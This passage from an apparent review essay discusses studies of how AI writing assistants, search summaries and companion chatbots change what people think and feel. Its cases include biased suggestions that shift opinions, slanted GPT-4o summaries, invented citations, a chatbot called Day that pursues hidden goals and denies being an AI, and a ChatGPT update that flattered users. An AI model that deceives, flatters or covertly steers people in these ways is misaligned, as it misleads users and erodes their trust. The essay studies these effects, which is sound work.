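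All the attitude experiments used assistants with a strong, deliberate bias and measured attitudes soon after a single session. They show that writing with an assistant can change what people think about an issue, but not how much an ordinary assistant does so or whether the change lasts.

### How a suggestion becomes part of the text

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied the writing process itself. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a biased assistant and then watched a replay of their session. An interviewer paused the replay when a suggestion appeared and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers also analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

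Classical theories of writing hold that people first search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. The participants started this way, recalling friends they had made online or a relative who had quarreled about politics. But people pause to think, and the assistant offered a suggestion after a pause of one or two seconds, often before the writer had finished forming the next idea. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence."

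Participants then judged the suggestion, which they found easier than coming up with their own sentence. Many accepted a sentence if they broadly agreed with it, or if it merely did not contradict what they had planned to write. One participant had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

After accepting a suggested sentence, people made it theirs by shortening it, replacing words they would not use or adding an example from their own lives, but they usually kept the idea. Even a rejected suggestion could influence what an essay covered. One participant who disliked the assistant's optimism spent the essay replying to points it had raised.

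Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*. The writer still thinks, but mostly in response to sentences that appear on the screen. Participants still felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One noticed in the replay that the essay had drifted from a neutral position, but was comfortable with this because they could always have taken the text back.

The logs fit this description. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in the parts they typed themselves were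 1.65 times as high.

These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. Someone already writing about bullying will get more suggestions about bullying, since the model continues their text. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant. In that comparison, the two assistants led to essays about different topics.

The model was also old, from the GPT-3 family, and Bhat and colleagues deliberately made it opinionated and quick to interrupt so that the process would be easy to see. It is unclear whether newer assistants would influence writers more or less. Participants admired the polished sentences and sometimes took them as a sign of expertise, so a more fluent model might influence them more. But an assistant that writes only on request might influence them less, because it does not interrupt their thinking.

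The interviews help explain why writing changes attitudes, a question that Williams-Ceci and colleagues left open. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or simply have more arguments for one side in mind. Reactive writing suggests that the first two explanations could apply even to people who accepted no text and wrote every word themselves, because a person can reject a suggested sentence and still write about its topic. The third explanation doesn't depend on what people wrote, and it fits the participants who said that a suggestion had brought up problems they would not have thought of. None of the studies can distinguish between the three.

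### Is this embodiment?

Inline suggestions are a poor fit for embodiment in terms of attention, because people have to read a suggestion before they can use it, whereas they look through glasses. Some of Bhat's participants found the suggestions intrusive, and one typed as fast as possible to keep them from appearing.

The answers about authorship, failure and checking fit much better. Participants regarded the finished text as their own, though some less firmly than others. They considered a suggestion bad when it did not sound like them or match their experience. They checked suggestions against their own opinions and hardly ever against an outside source, whereas someone using the assistant to learn about social media would check outside sources. The relation is therefore mixed, because the writer reads what the assistant produces while composing and then addresses other people through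 the result.

Verbeek's composite intentionality describes the reading part quite well. The assistant selects some aspects of a topic, such as addiction, and the writer responds to them. Most people in the experiments did not realize that the assistant was selecting, whereas everybody knows that a thermometer shows only temperature.

Writers can also accept an assistant's sentences without reading them to the end. Two of Bhat's participants began doing this after a few good suggestions led them to trust the assistant. It became almost as transparent to them as a keyboard is to a practiced typist, although a typist can predict what each key will do and these writers could not know how a sentence would end. An assistant may thus be most transparent when its user has the least control over the text.

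Yaghoobian argues that writers and their tools have always shaped each other, and would object to the idea that a tool either disappears into the writer or stands apart as a partner. When Friedrich Nietzsche's eyesight was failing, he turned to a typewriter and remarked that "our writing tools are also working on our thoughts". Handwriting also depends on a tool, and people need years of practice before they stop noticing the pen. Language models differ from these tools because they belong to a much larger network of data, developers and other users, most of which the interface hides.

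Yaghoobian also argues that a model can widen a writer's possibilities as well as narrow them, drawing on a 2022 study of professional writers by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues. The novelist Ken Liu answered the model's odd suggestions with "Yes, and …" to follow routes Liu would not otherwise have explored. The writers also related to the same software in different ways. Eugenia Triantafyllou gave it a name, while the poet Diana Hamilton avoided its chatbot, disliking the pretense of talking to a person.

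As this history suggests, the "unaided" control groups in the experiments still had a tool, because they wrote on computers. Nobody can compare assisted writing with writing that involves no tool. The history also shows that outside ideas can be welcome. Liu wanted surprises, whereas someone explaining their position on the death penalty presumably wants to convey a view they already hold.

But Yaghoobian makes the pen and the language model seem more alike than they are. A pen affects how people write, and perhaps how long their sentences are, but it does not make it easier to argue against the death penalty than for it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues could randomly assign people to assistants with different opinions, an experiment with no equivalent for pens. Yaghoobian also concludes that the writer and tool write together as a whole, rather than either one writing alone. Readers, however,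 see a person's name on the text and draw conclusions about that person.

### How readers see the writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured what readers conclude about writers and their opinions. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, and for each proposal listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI was involved.

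People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were small. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of these cases, they said the AI version expressed their opinion better. Convenience is unlikely to explain the preference, since they had already written a paragraph themselves.

Readers judged the same person differently when they read the AI version. On 100-point scales, the writer seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and the text seemed 23.4 points more informative. The writer also seemed more optimistic and less angry. Readers were much more likely to think the writer was well educated, had a high income and was a native speaker of English. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way.

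Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions, but they compare the AI version with the person's own paragraph, which may itself be misleading. Someone who holds a firm view but writes hesitantly could be better represented by the AI version, as many participants believed they were. This cannot fully explain the differences, because the AI paragraphs also made people look more alike. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than three. An assistant that brought out each person's real view would be less likely to push everyone toward the same level.

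Participants liked the idea of seeming clearer and better informed, but most did not want to seem more extreme. Yet when Röttger and colleagues showed another group a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, people liked the AI text just as much and edited it no more often. The notice failed much as the warnings about biased suggestions did, though it concerned how people appear to others rather than what they believe.

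Changing the model worked better, though an instruction to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used a program trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but people preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen versions also made writers seem less confident and less clear, because readers tend to perceive these qualities together with extremity. A company that trains its assistant on users' preferences would therefore have little reason to make this change.

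The altered impressions can affect readers' decisions and opinions. In one follow-up study, readers received 20 pence and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They gave about 1.6 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another study, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than people's own text did. Both effects were larger when the AI version had changed readers' impressions more, and AI versions that had changed impressions little were no more persuasive than the person's own text. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that the distortion causes the effects. But the AI changed impressions most where the person's own writing was weakest, so part of the advantage may come from comparing a good paragraph with a poor one.

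The study covered only political opinions, and its models are no longer the newest. Readers might react differently to job applications, or to personal messages that an assistant has scripted. Still, the study shows a side of embodiment that Ihde's examples of perception leave out. People who wear glasses can see the street through them, but people who write through an assistant cannot see how they look to the reader, and their own approval of the text is a poor guide to the impression they make.

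### What the feeling of authorship shows

People feel less ownership of a text when they write less of it, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a paper on creative writing with AI. Feeling ownership is not quite the same as claiming authorship, though. In one of these studies, by Draxler and colleagues, people were more likely to claim authorship of a text when an AI had helped them than when another person had.

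People also mean different things by ownership. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), some participants said a text was theirs because it contained their ideas, and others because they had done the writing. *PeerPen* (2026) studied a tool that helps people write supportive replies in online mental health groups. Users kept a stronger sense of ownership when the reply began with their own intent and they decided where the AI contributed. One user described the work as about "50-50". Another felt that the reply, however good, was not their own, because they had not written it.

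The feeling of authorship is good evidence about how people relate to an assistant. It also reflects facts such as who typed the text and who could reject a sentence. Bhat's participants were right that they had the final say, but they could choose only among the suggestions they saw, and they could not know which topics a different assistant would have raised.

For the same reason, the feeling is weak evidence that an assistant has had no influence. In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Of those whose views it supported, 34% said yes, compared with about 20% of those it contradicted. People may have credited the assistant more readily when it agreed with them, or it may have affected them less when it did not. In either case, asking people whether an assistant influenced them cannot replace measuring their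 opinions before and after.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. Some evidence supports this habit. One *PeerPen* user felt most secure about ownership when writing the reply first. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers' impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points when the model had received only a rating of agreement, but by 4.8 points when it had rewritten the person's full paragraph. None of these experiments tested whether writing first also protects the writer's attitudes.

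## What changes when people learn about the world from its answers?

Tom, who asked an assistant to compare two cities, wants to learn something rather than express it. His relation to the assistant is hermeneutic, like that of someone reading a thermometer. But an assistant differs from a thermometer in ways that affect both what readers learn and how they can be mistaken.

### From a thermometer to an answer

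A thermometer has a fixed temperature scale, so anyone who uses it knows beforehand what kind of reading to expect. An assistant produces free text, and its user may not know beforehand what the answer will cover. The assistant gave Tom information on rents, commuting times and schools, so its answer determined both which features of the cities to compare and how each city did on them.

The maker can also calibrate a thermometer by checking that it shows 0 °C in melting ice and 100 °C in boiling water. If it is right at both points, it will be roughly right in between. Free text has no such reference points. Much of a model's training rewards text that is probable or that raters prefer, and a false sentence can be both. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, report that when one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023, it dated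 the Mona Lisa to 1815, although Leonardo da Vinci died in 1519. In July it answered 1502, which is about right, and nothing in the wording showed which date was more accurate. Current models rarely make mistakes this crude. But a correct date for a famous painting is still poor evidence that a model will be right about rents in a small city, because a model tends to be less reliable on topics that its training data cover thinly.

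Finally, a thermometer shows everyone the same number, whereas an assistant's answer depends on the question. Someone who asks why raw milk is healthy will probably get different facts from someone who asks whether it is dangerous, and both sets may be accurate. This is also the assistant's great advantage, because Tom can ask what a figure includes or mention that his father is elderly, and the next answer will take that into account. The drawback is that his assumptions help determine what he reads.

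### Does the model interpret?

In Ihde's account, only the person interprets. Soraj Hongladarom argued in 2020 that facial recognition changes this, because the software matches a face to a name before anyone looks at the screen. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* credits Hongladarom with the term "double mediation" for cases where a person perceives a world that a machine has already interpreted. The screen mediates in the ordinary way by showing a guard something, but it shows the software's conclusion about who is standing there.

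Learning about the world from an AI's answers resembles Verbeek's composite intentionality, but it leaves the person less to interpret. Viewers of Hooijmans's long-exposure photographs still have to work out what each photograph shows. A guard who reads a name on a screen has much less to work out, as does someone who reads a finished paragraph comparing two cities.

In *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024) extend the idea to language models. They write the relation as I → ChatGPT → (data-)world, where the data-world is the world as it appears in the model's data. Someone who asks for the best places to travel in summer gets an arrangement of what people have written about places. Assistants that search the web add more recent descriptions, but these are still descriptions.

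Hongladarom and van der Vaeren also make the stronger claim that the model itself interprets. A printed book doesn't interpret anything, since an author put the words there and a reader works out what they mean. But ChatGPT has to produce a fitting reply to a question that may be new to it, and they think it could not do so without making some sense of the question.

An obvious objection is that a language model computes the probabilities of words and understands nothing. They reply that people also learn much about the world from texts, as they themselves did when they read other people's papers to write their own. Bats and insects make sense of their surroundings in ways foreign to us, so human experience cannot be the only standard for understanding. ChatGPT's statements that it does not really understand are weak evidence, because people trained it to say so. Describing the model as computing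 probabilities also does not explain why its answers make so much sense to readers.

The last reply is the best of these. "It computes probabilities" describes a procedure but leaves open what a network must have learned to carry it out well. Useful output does not establish understanding either, since a pocket calculator produces it without understanding arithmetic. The comparison with animals is weaker still, because a bat has to find food and avoid danger, and it is unclear what would matter to a language model in this way. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren call their argument speculative and grant that ChatGPT does not understand text entirely as people do.

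The mediation argument does not depend on whether the model understands its answers. If an enormous table with no understanding returned the same answers to the same questions, Tom would read the same comparison and come away with the same view of the cities. Razeghi (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, also separates understanding from influence. Razeghi reserves understanding for people, who live in a particular historical situation and can answer for their interpretations, and treats a model's outputs as "candidate readings" that guide action only when somebody takes them up. Whether the model understands would matter more for deciding if anyone or anything takes responsibility for an answer.

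### What a one-sided summary does to attitudes

If the selection of facts is what matters, changing only the selection should change what readers think. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a preregistered experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw an imitation search page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

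About a fifth of the participants, the control group, saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words by GPT-4o, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to emphasize either the benefits or the harms. The summaries drew only on the headlines and snippets of the twelve results, so the control group had access to the same information.

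Afterward, participants used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy. The table gives the average differences in points. A minus sign marks a shift toward the critical side.

| Outcome | Benefit summary, compared with none | Harm summary, compared with none | Top of the page, compared with the middle |
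|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 | clear only for harm summaries (−0.26) |
| Intention | +0.15 (not statistically clear) | −0.35 | no clear effect |
| Policy support | +0.06 (not statistically clear) | −0.34 | no clear effect |

People who read opposite summaries thus ended up more than three-quarters of a point apart in their attitudes, although their pages listed the same results. Each summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found among people who wrote with a biased assistant. The comparison is rough because the issues and scales were different, but it suggests that an assistant can affect people's views even when they write nothing.

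Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries shifted all three outcomes. That is true when they test both kinds of summary together, but when they test each kind separately, only the harm summaries clearly changed intentions and policy support. A direct comparison found no clear difference in strength between the two kinds, so the experiment does not settle whether warnings persuade people more than praise does.

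Whether a summary appeared at all mattered more than where it appeared on the page. A summary at the top changed attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, as one would expect if people give extra weight to what they read first, but it had no clear additional effect on intentions or policy support. A search company therefore could not remove a slanted summary's influence by moving it down the page.

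The benefit summaries affected attitudes more among people who knew little about the topic or generally trusted AI. This makes sense, but participants rated their familiarity only after seeing the page, so a summary may have changed how familiar the topic felt.

The experiment differs from everyday searching more than the page design suggests. Participants did not choose the question, could not click on the results and typically finished the whole study in under five minutes. No group read a balanced summary, or a slanted one by a human editor. The results therefore show the effect of one-sided emphasis, and a box in a newspaper might have the same effect. AI mainly adds reach, because a search engine can now put a slanted summary on the results page for almost any question.

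### Why readers trust an opaque source

Participants could not see the instruction behind the summary they read. Heersmink and colleagues help explain why readers might not notice that such information is missing. "Transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings in writing about technology. It can describe a device that people look through, like glasses, or a system that they can look into to see why it produced a result. An assistant is transparent to practiced users in the first sense, because they no longer notice the text box and they understand the sentences without effort. But they usually cannot find out which texts an answer derives from or why the assistant gave it. Heersmink and colleagues argue that the ease of use encourages trust, while the opacity makes it hard to tell whether that trust is justified.

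People face a similar difficulty with human experts, since most of us cannot follow the models that climate scientists use. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed clues that help in such cases, including an expert's track record, their interests and biases, and what other experts think of them. Heersmink and colleagues find that these clues work poorly for language models. ChatGPT's success in legal and medical exams may not carry over to obscure topics. Users who do not know the training data can hardly judge its biases. Other experts cannot help much either, because even specialists often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, whereas somebody who understands how an instrument works can usually vouch for its readings.

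An answer also looks like testimony, meaning someone's word that something is true. Some philosophers think we may believe a speaker we can understand unless we have a reason to doubt them. Others think we first need positive reasons to trust the speaker, and a clear, confident and consistent manner can seem to provide them. An assistant's false answers can be as clear and confident as its true ones, so a user who follows either view could be misled.

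This complicates the classification of Tom's relation as hermeneutic. His attention is on the cities, but he may believe the figures partly because something that sounds knowledgeable has answered him personally, which is not why people believe a thermometer. The feeling of dealing with an other can strengthen a hermeneutic relation even when the user is hardly thinking about the assistant.

When users notice an error, they tend to stop and may begin to doubt the earlier answers. But they need to know something about the topic to notice one. Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's assistant at the time, for short essays with references on a theory that one of them knew well. Both essays cited publications that do not exist. A specialist could see this almost at once, but a student might have believed the publications were real.

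Their argument rests on philosophical analysis and on products from 2023, when ChatGPT could not search the web. Many assistants now link to their sources, which has changed the problem. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes a study in which 15 researchers thought aloud while using such tools. "I'm sure that's a real citation," one said, "but there really is no connection." Eleven of the 15 found they had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking, and ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as getting an overview of the literature. Fluent answers had evidently not lulled these researchers into trust, but they check sources for a living and are better placed than most users to see that a citation doesn't fit.

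An experiment can detect misplaced trust only if some of the answers it shows people are wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judge eight answers, four of them false, and earn 25 cents for each correct judgment, so someone who believes every answer earns only half of the possible bonus. Participants also rate how much they trust the system, which lets the researchers compare these ratings with the answers people accept.

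Heersmink and colleagues recommend that assistants point to their sources and indicate how likely an answer is to be right. But a number alone may not be much use. The materials for another experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), include a message that the AI has judged a claim false "with 31% certainty". Some participants also get an explanation of the uncertainty, such as that a contradiction in the evidence raises the system's certainty that the claim is false. Participants then choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Such an explanation at least gives readers somewhere to start checking. It also takes time to read, and Heersmink and colleagues acknowledge that such additions will interrupt the easy conversation that people like about these products.

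### Answers about the past

People can check a thermometer reading by stepping outside, but they can't observe the First World War directly. They know about it only through records, monuments, films and other people's accounts, which makes the past a good case for studying what a new source of answers changes. Matei (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence and collective remembering*, compares what search engines and generative AI produce when asked about that war.

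Matei examines the standards by which people accept an account of the past, which Matei calls "mnemotechnic values". A search engine leads to records that existed before anyone typed the question, so people naturally ask whether a record is authentic and accurate. A conversational AI writes its account in reply to the user, and changes it as the user asks for more detail or another point of view. Matei argues that people will increasingly value an account for being responsive and meaningful to them, and that accuracy and authenticity will gradually stop being the main standards. In Matei's view, people would not necessarily become less responsible toward the past, but their idea of what that responsibility involves could change.

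If this happened, it would be a value effect in the full sense, because people would consider different things important. But comparing outputs cannot show that it has happened, and Matei's own account of search engines gives some reason to doubt it. People distrusted search engines at first because they worried about accuracy, and came to rely on them as they improved. They kept accuracy as their standard through that change of technology, and could do the same with conversational AI. For example, a historian may enjoy questioning an assistant about the war and still want to see the document.

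Yasseri (2025) worries that language models could standardize collective memory and so reduce the diversity of what societies remember. This concern is compatible with Matei's about a personal, responsive past, although the two seem opposed. A million people could each have their own conversation about the war, in a tone that suits them, and still hear about the same few battles. Researchers could test this by having people learn about an event either from an assistant or from library books, then comparing how much the accounts within each group differ a month later.

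### What answers amplify and reduce, and how to notice

Patterns in a model's training data shape what its answers include, and some of these patterns bear directly on values. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, calls language models "hermeneutic instruments" and reviews research on what they favor. Naous and colleagues had models complete Arabic sentences about food, drinks and personal names. The models, including those built specifically for Arabic, chose Western examples disproportionately often. Sukiennik and colleagues compared the values in ten models' answers with those of 20 countries. The answers tended toward the middle and matched the United States best, even when the model came from another country.

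These studies measured models, so they do not show that readers adopt the values they meet. They do indicate that an answer is likely to amplify what people have often written, especially in English, and positions near the middle. It is harder to see what an answer reduces. Razeghi mentions dissenting opinions in court cases, disputes among scholars and the views of religious minorities. A summary can omit all of these without saying anything false. It can also remove the signs of who holds a view, which a list of search results at least partly preserves.

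Razeghi recommends that users routinely ask for alternative readings, the assumptions behind an answer and the passages that support it. Checking those passages is the surest way to catch a false claim or a citation that does not support its claim. It would not have helped much in the search experiment, because participants who compared the summary with the results would have found support for it on the same page. Only someone who looked for results the summary had left out could have seen the slant.

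Asking the assistant for the other side is quick and often works, but the reply comes from the same model and may have the same gaps. Rephrasing the question can also show that an answer depended on the wording, as when "Why is raw milk healthy?" and "Why is raw milk dangerous?" both produce confident answers. People who know another language can ask in that language too, and anyone can consult an independent source, such as a local newspaper or someone who lives in the city they are asking about.

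Readers are most likely to notice an omission when they already have some idea of what a complete answer would contain. Before asking for a comparison, Tom could write down what he wants from a city. If being near his father is on the list, he will see that the comparison doesn't mention it.

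## What changes when people treat it as someone?

When Farah spent an evening talking over her job offer with an assistant, she was in an alterity relation with it. Researchers' predictions about how such a conversation will affect her depend partly on what they think the assistant is.

### What kind of other?

Ihde's examples of quasi-others include a spinning top, a toy robot, a sports car and a computer. Each moves or responds a little unpredictably, as though it had a life of its own, and can hold a person's attention. But a category that includes both a spinning top and a machine that answers questions does little to explain why people confide in the machine and not the top.

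Penttilä and Mertanen, whose 2025 paper Mykhailov cites in this debate, think Ihde left the concept ambiguous. They read him as subtly, and perhaps unintentionally, stressing the person's part in turning a technology into an other. This emphasis conflicts with the postphenomenological principle that person and technology shape each other, and they think it also keeps postphenomenologists from dealing fully with ethical questions. For example, if otherness comes mostly from the user, a company that gives its chatbot a name, a memory and a warm manner seems to have little to do with the attachment that follows.

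Other postphenomenologists want a separate category for machines that converse. Kanemitsu argued in 2019 that people meet social robots as an "another-other", which is closer to a human being than a quasi-other is, and later work extends this to chatbots. On this view, chatbots have an "inbetweenness", a play on the Japanese philosopher Watsuji's idea that human existence lies in the relations between people. A chatbot has no such existence, but its purpose is to relate to someone, and unlike older programs it can respond to almost anything a person brings up. It falls somewhere between the spinning top and a friend. How close it comes to a friend depends on the product and on what the user expects, and users can go back to seeing it as a gadget after it badly misreads a single sentence.

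This describes well why a chatbot is more absorbing than a top. It is less helpful on what the conversation does to the person.

### A reflection, or a partner in conversation?

*The AI Amplifier Effect* draws on more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with an AI. It describes a closed loop in which users help to create the partner whose replies then feel authentic to them. Because the AI offers almost no friction, it intensifies whatever emotional state the user brought to it. This could explain why AI companions seem to relieve loneliness in some people and deepen dependence in others.

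Such an explanation fits almost any outcome. If a user is doing well, one can say that the AI amplified their strengths, and if they are doing badly, that it amplified their troubles. Interviews with people who are already in a relationship with an AI cannot establish how they felt before it began. But researchers could test the idea by measuring people's mood and then giving a random half of them an AI companion. If the idea is right, the differences in mood between people in that half should grow. The average might not change, so a trial that reported only averages could miss the effect.

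Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, objects to the common view that a chatbot merely simulates conversation. A computer that models a storm produces no rain, but a computer that multiplies two numbers really multiplies them. Whether a computer can converse or only simulate conversation depends on what conversation consists of. According to Denis, people in a conversation address each other, take up what the other has said, build a common topic and can change its direction. All of this happens when a researcher puts a hypothesis to a chatbot, disputes its objection and receives a revised one. A book can also change a reader's mind, but its text doesn't change in response to the reader's objections.

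Denis sees an important objection to this. Someone who makes a claim in conversation can be asked to justify it, and someone who makes a promise has to keep it, but a chatbot can produce the words of a promise or an apology without being bound by them. Denis therefore argues that conversation with a chatbot has *interactional reciprocity*, in which each contribution affects the next, but not *normative reciprocity*, in which both sides are responsible for what they say.

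The two descriptions are compatible, because a conversation can be real in Denis's sense even if the assistant mostly restates the user's own view in better words. Suppose the assistant tells Farah that moving would be brave, and she moves and regrets it. A friend who had said the same would probably feel some responsibility and might be more careful next time. The assistant influenced her decision through a real exchange, but nobody in that exchange is accountable for the advice.

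### A month with Day

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) could study both sides of such exchanges because they wrote the instructions for the chatbot, Day. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* reports that 22 adults talked with Day for an average of 26 days and sent about 168 messages each. Before each session, one language model read the person's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories and some goals for the conversation. A second model used this material to write Day's replies.

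Day also followed one of two hidden strategies. In the "vertical" version, it stayed on a subject and asked probing questions even when the person tried to avoid them. In the "horizontal" version, it became "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the participants experienced both. They told Day to present itself as human, although the consent form said it was an AI. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

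In an interview afterward, the interviewer disclosed all this in three stages. For the first 20 minutes, participants reread their own conversations and picked out moments that struck them. They then read excerpts from other people's conversations with Day, which led some to wonder whether replies that had seemed personal were part of a pattern. Finally, the interviewer showed them Day's profile of them, its stored memories, its tactics and its goals.

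Eleven of the 22 participants said that Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. Day did have goals for each session, but they came from a procedure the researchers had set up. The participants had noticed real steering and attributed it to Day, the only party they could see.

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently after the disclosure, though not in the same way. One now thought of Day as "the mastermind of our conversation". Another was unmoved and said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. Half looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn something about them. One had believed that Day noticed their reluctance to go deeper, then learned that the horizontal version never went deep with anyone. Participants still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on".

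This persistence is weak evidence that they still experienced Day as an agent. People also say that a printer refuses to print, though hardly anyone thinks the printer has made a decision. Such phrases are shorter than an accurate description of the software. For stronger evidence, the researchers would need to compare how people talk about Day and about other programs after learning how they work.

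Participants' actions are more informative. Twelve acted on Day's suggestions. One went to a bookstore with his girlfriend because Day had proposed it, and others stopped mid-chat to meditate, then came back to report on it. A participant who had been telling Day absurd stories stopped because it felt like being mean to someone. Another thought they had hurt its feelings and needed to make up for it. Feeling indebted to a chatbot is a small value effect, since it changes what a person thinks they ought to do.

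None of this required people to believe that Day was human, and the pretense often spoiled the experience. Five participants objected when Day claimed to have done something physical, such as making coffee, and one said that "I can't eat lunch, I'm not human" would have been more immersive.

The participants were mostly students and young professionals whom the researchers found through acquaintances. The researchers paid them about $37 each and told them to talk as if they were in a coffee shop where others could overhear. Some said they opened up more, or less, because it was a study. We therefore cannot use the numbers to estimate how common these reactions are among people who choose a companion for themselves.

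### Attachment without illusion

Yun and colleagues call the participants' attitude *pragmatic anthropomorphism*, meaning that people deal with a chatbot socially while remembering that it is artificial. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues found something similar in *Digital Companionship* (2026), for which they surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, and interviewed 30 such users. People formed deep attachments to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities, which Manoli and colleagues call *bounded personhood*. This occurred with both products, although their makers advertise them for different purposes. Some people used ChatGPT as a confidant, and others used Replika to help them write.

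Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does not seem to prevent suffering. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. People who knew the companion was software still described guilt, a sense of obligation and grief. Because the researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, their collection can't show how common these feelings are.

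Namvarpour and colleagues also break otherness into parts. A companion responds to what the user has just said, keeps a memory of earlier conversations, and seems to have its own point of view. This breakdown is more useful for research than the word "quasi-other" because developers can vary the parts separately, for example by switching off the memory for some users and leaving everything else the same.

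Companies sometimes make such changes for their own reasons, and users' reactions provide some of the clearest evidence that otherness matters. In February 2023, the maker of Replika removed sexual roleplay from the app. People who had known their companions for months or years found them "cold", or "a different person". According to *The AI Amplifier Effect*, moderators of a users' forum posted suicide hotline numbers, and the company later restored the feature for existing users. A loss of arguments or information cannot explain this distress, since the update removed neither. The people who posted were presumably the most upset, but customers do not normally grieve when a product changes.

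Something similar happened by accident in the Day study. One participant had built a warm relationship with Day in Italian. Then a technical reset erased Day's memory and changed its gender, and Yun and colleagues report that she felt she had lost her "bestie".

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) argues that philosophers have overlooked the role a company plays in all these cases. The company determines how the companion responds, can change this at any time and can end the companion altogether. Philosophers usually ask whether an AI has the right qualities to be a friend, as if only the user and the AI were involved. Ihde's formula for the alterity relation doesn't include the company either.

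Lange compares this with an ordinary friendship, which meets three conditions: each friend's contributions are their own, no outsider can decide how the friends treat each other, and no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship continues. A relationship with a companion meets none of these conditions. Lange concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to encourage users to bring the trust and commitment of a personal relationship to a product with this structure. Users feel bound to a partner that owes them nothing. They are emotionally vulnerable to a company that takes no part in the conversation, and if the companion starts acting coldly, nobody within the relationship can explain or apologize.

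Outsiders affect human relationships too. An employer can order its staff to be less friendly to customers, and a therapist can change how a patient sees an old friend. Lange argues that these influences are partial and that people can resist them, while a companion cannot resist an update.

Companies also use this power to protect people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse harmful ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI made both decisions alone, and most people would be glad of the second. This does not refute Lange, who objects to the lack of accountability rather than to every change, but it does mean that a rule against changing companions would be a bad remedy. Users also have some influence as customers. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in August 2025, their complaints brought about its temporary return, as Manoli and colleagues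 note. They could not have achieved this by talking to the model.

### Does the partner persuade, or do the arguments?

The best evidence on whether talking to an AI changes a person's opinions about other things comes from randomized experiments, since grief over a companion does not show this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with a total of 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The discussions covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

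Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation, which allows a comparison between an assistant that replies and a fixed text. The table shows this comparison alongside the other things Hackenburg and colleagues varied.

| Change | Additional shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 |
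| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a general instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict opinion change (open-source models) | +2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Using information about the participant | +0.43 |

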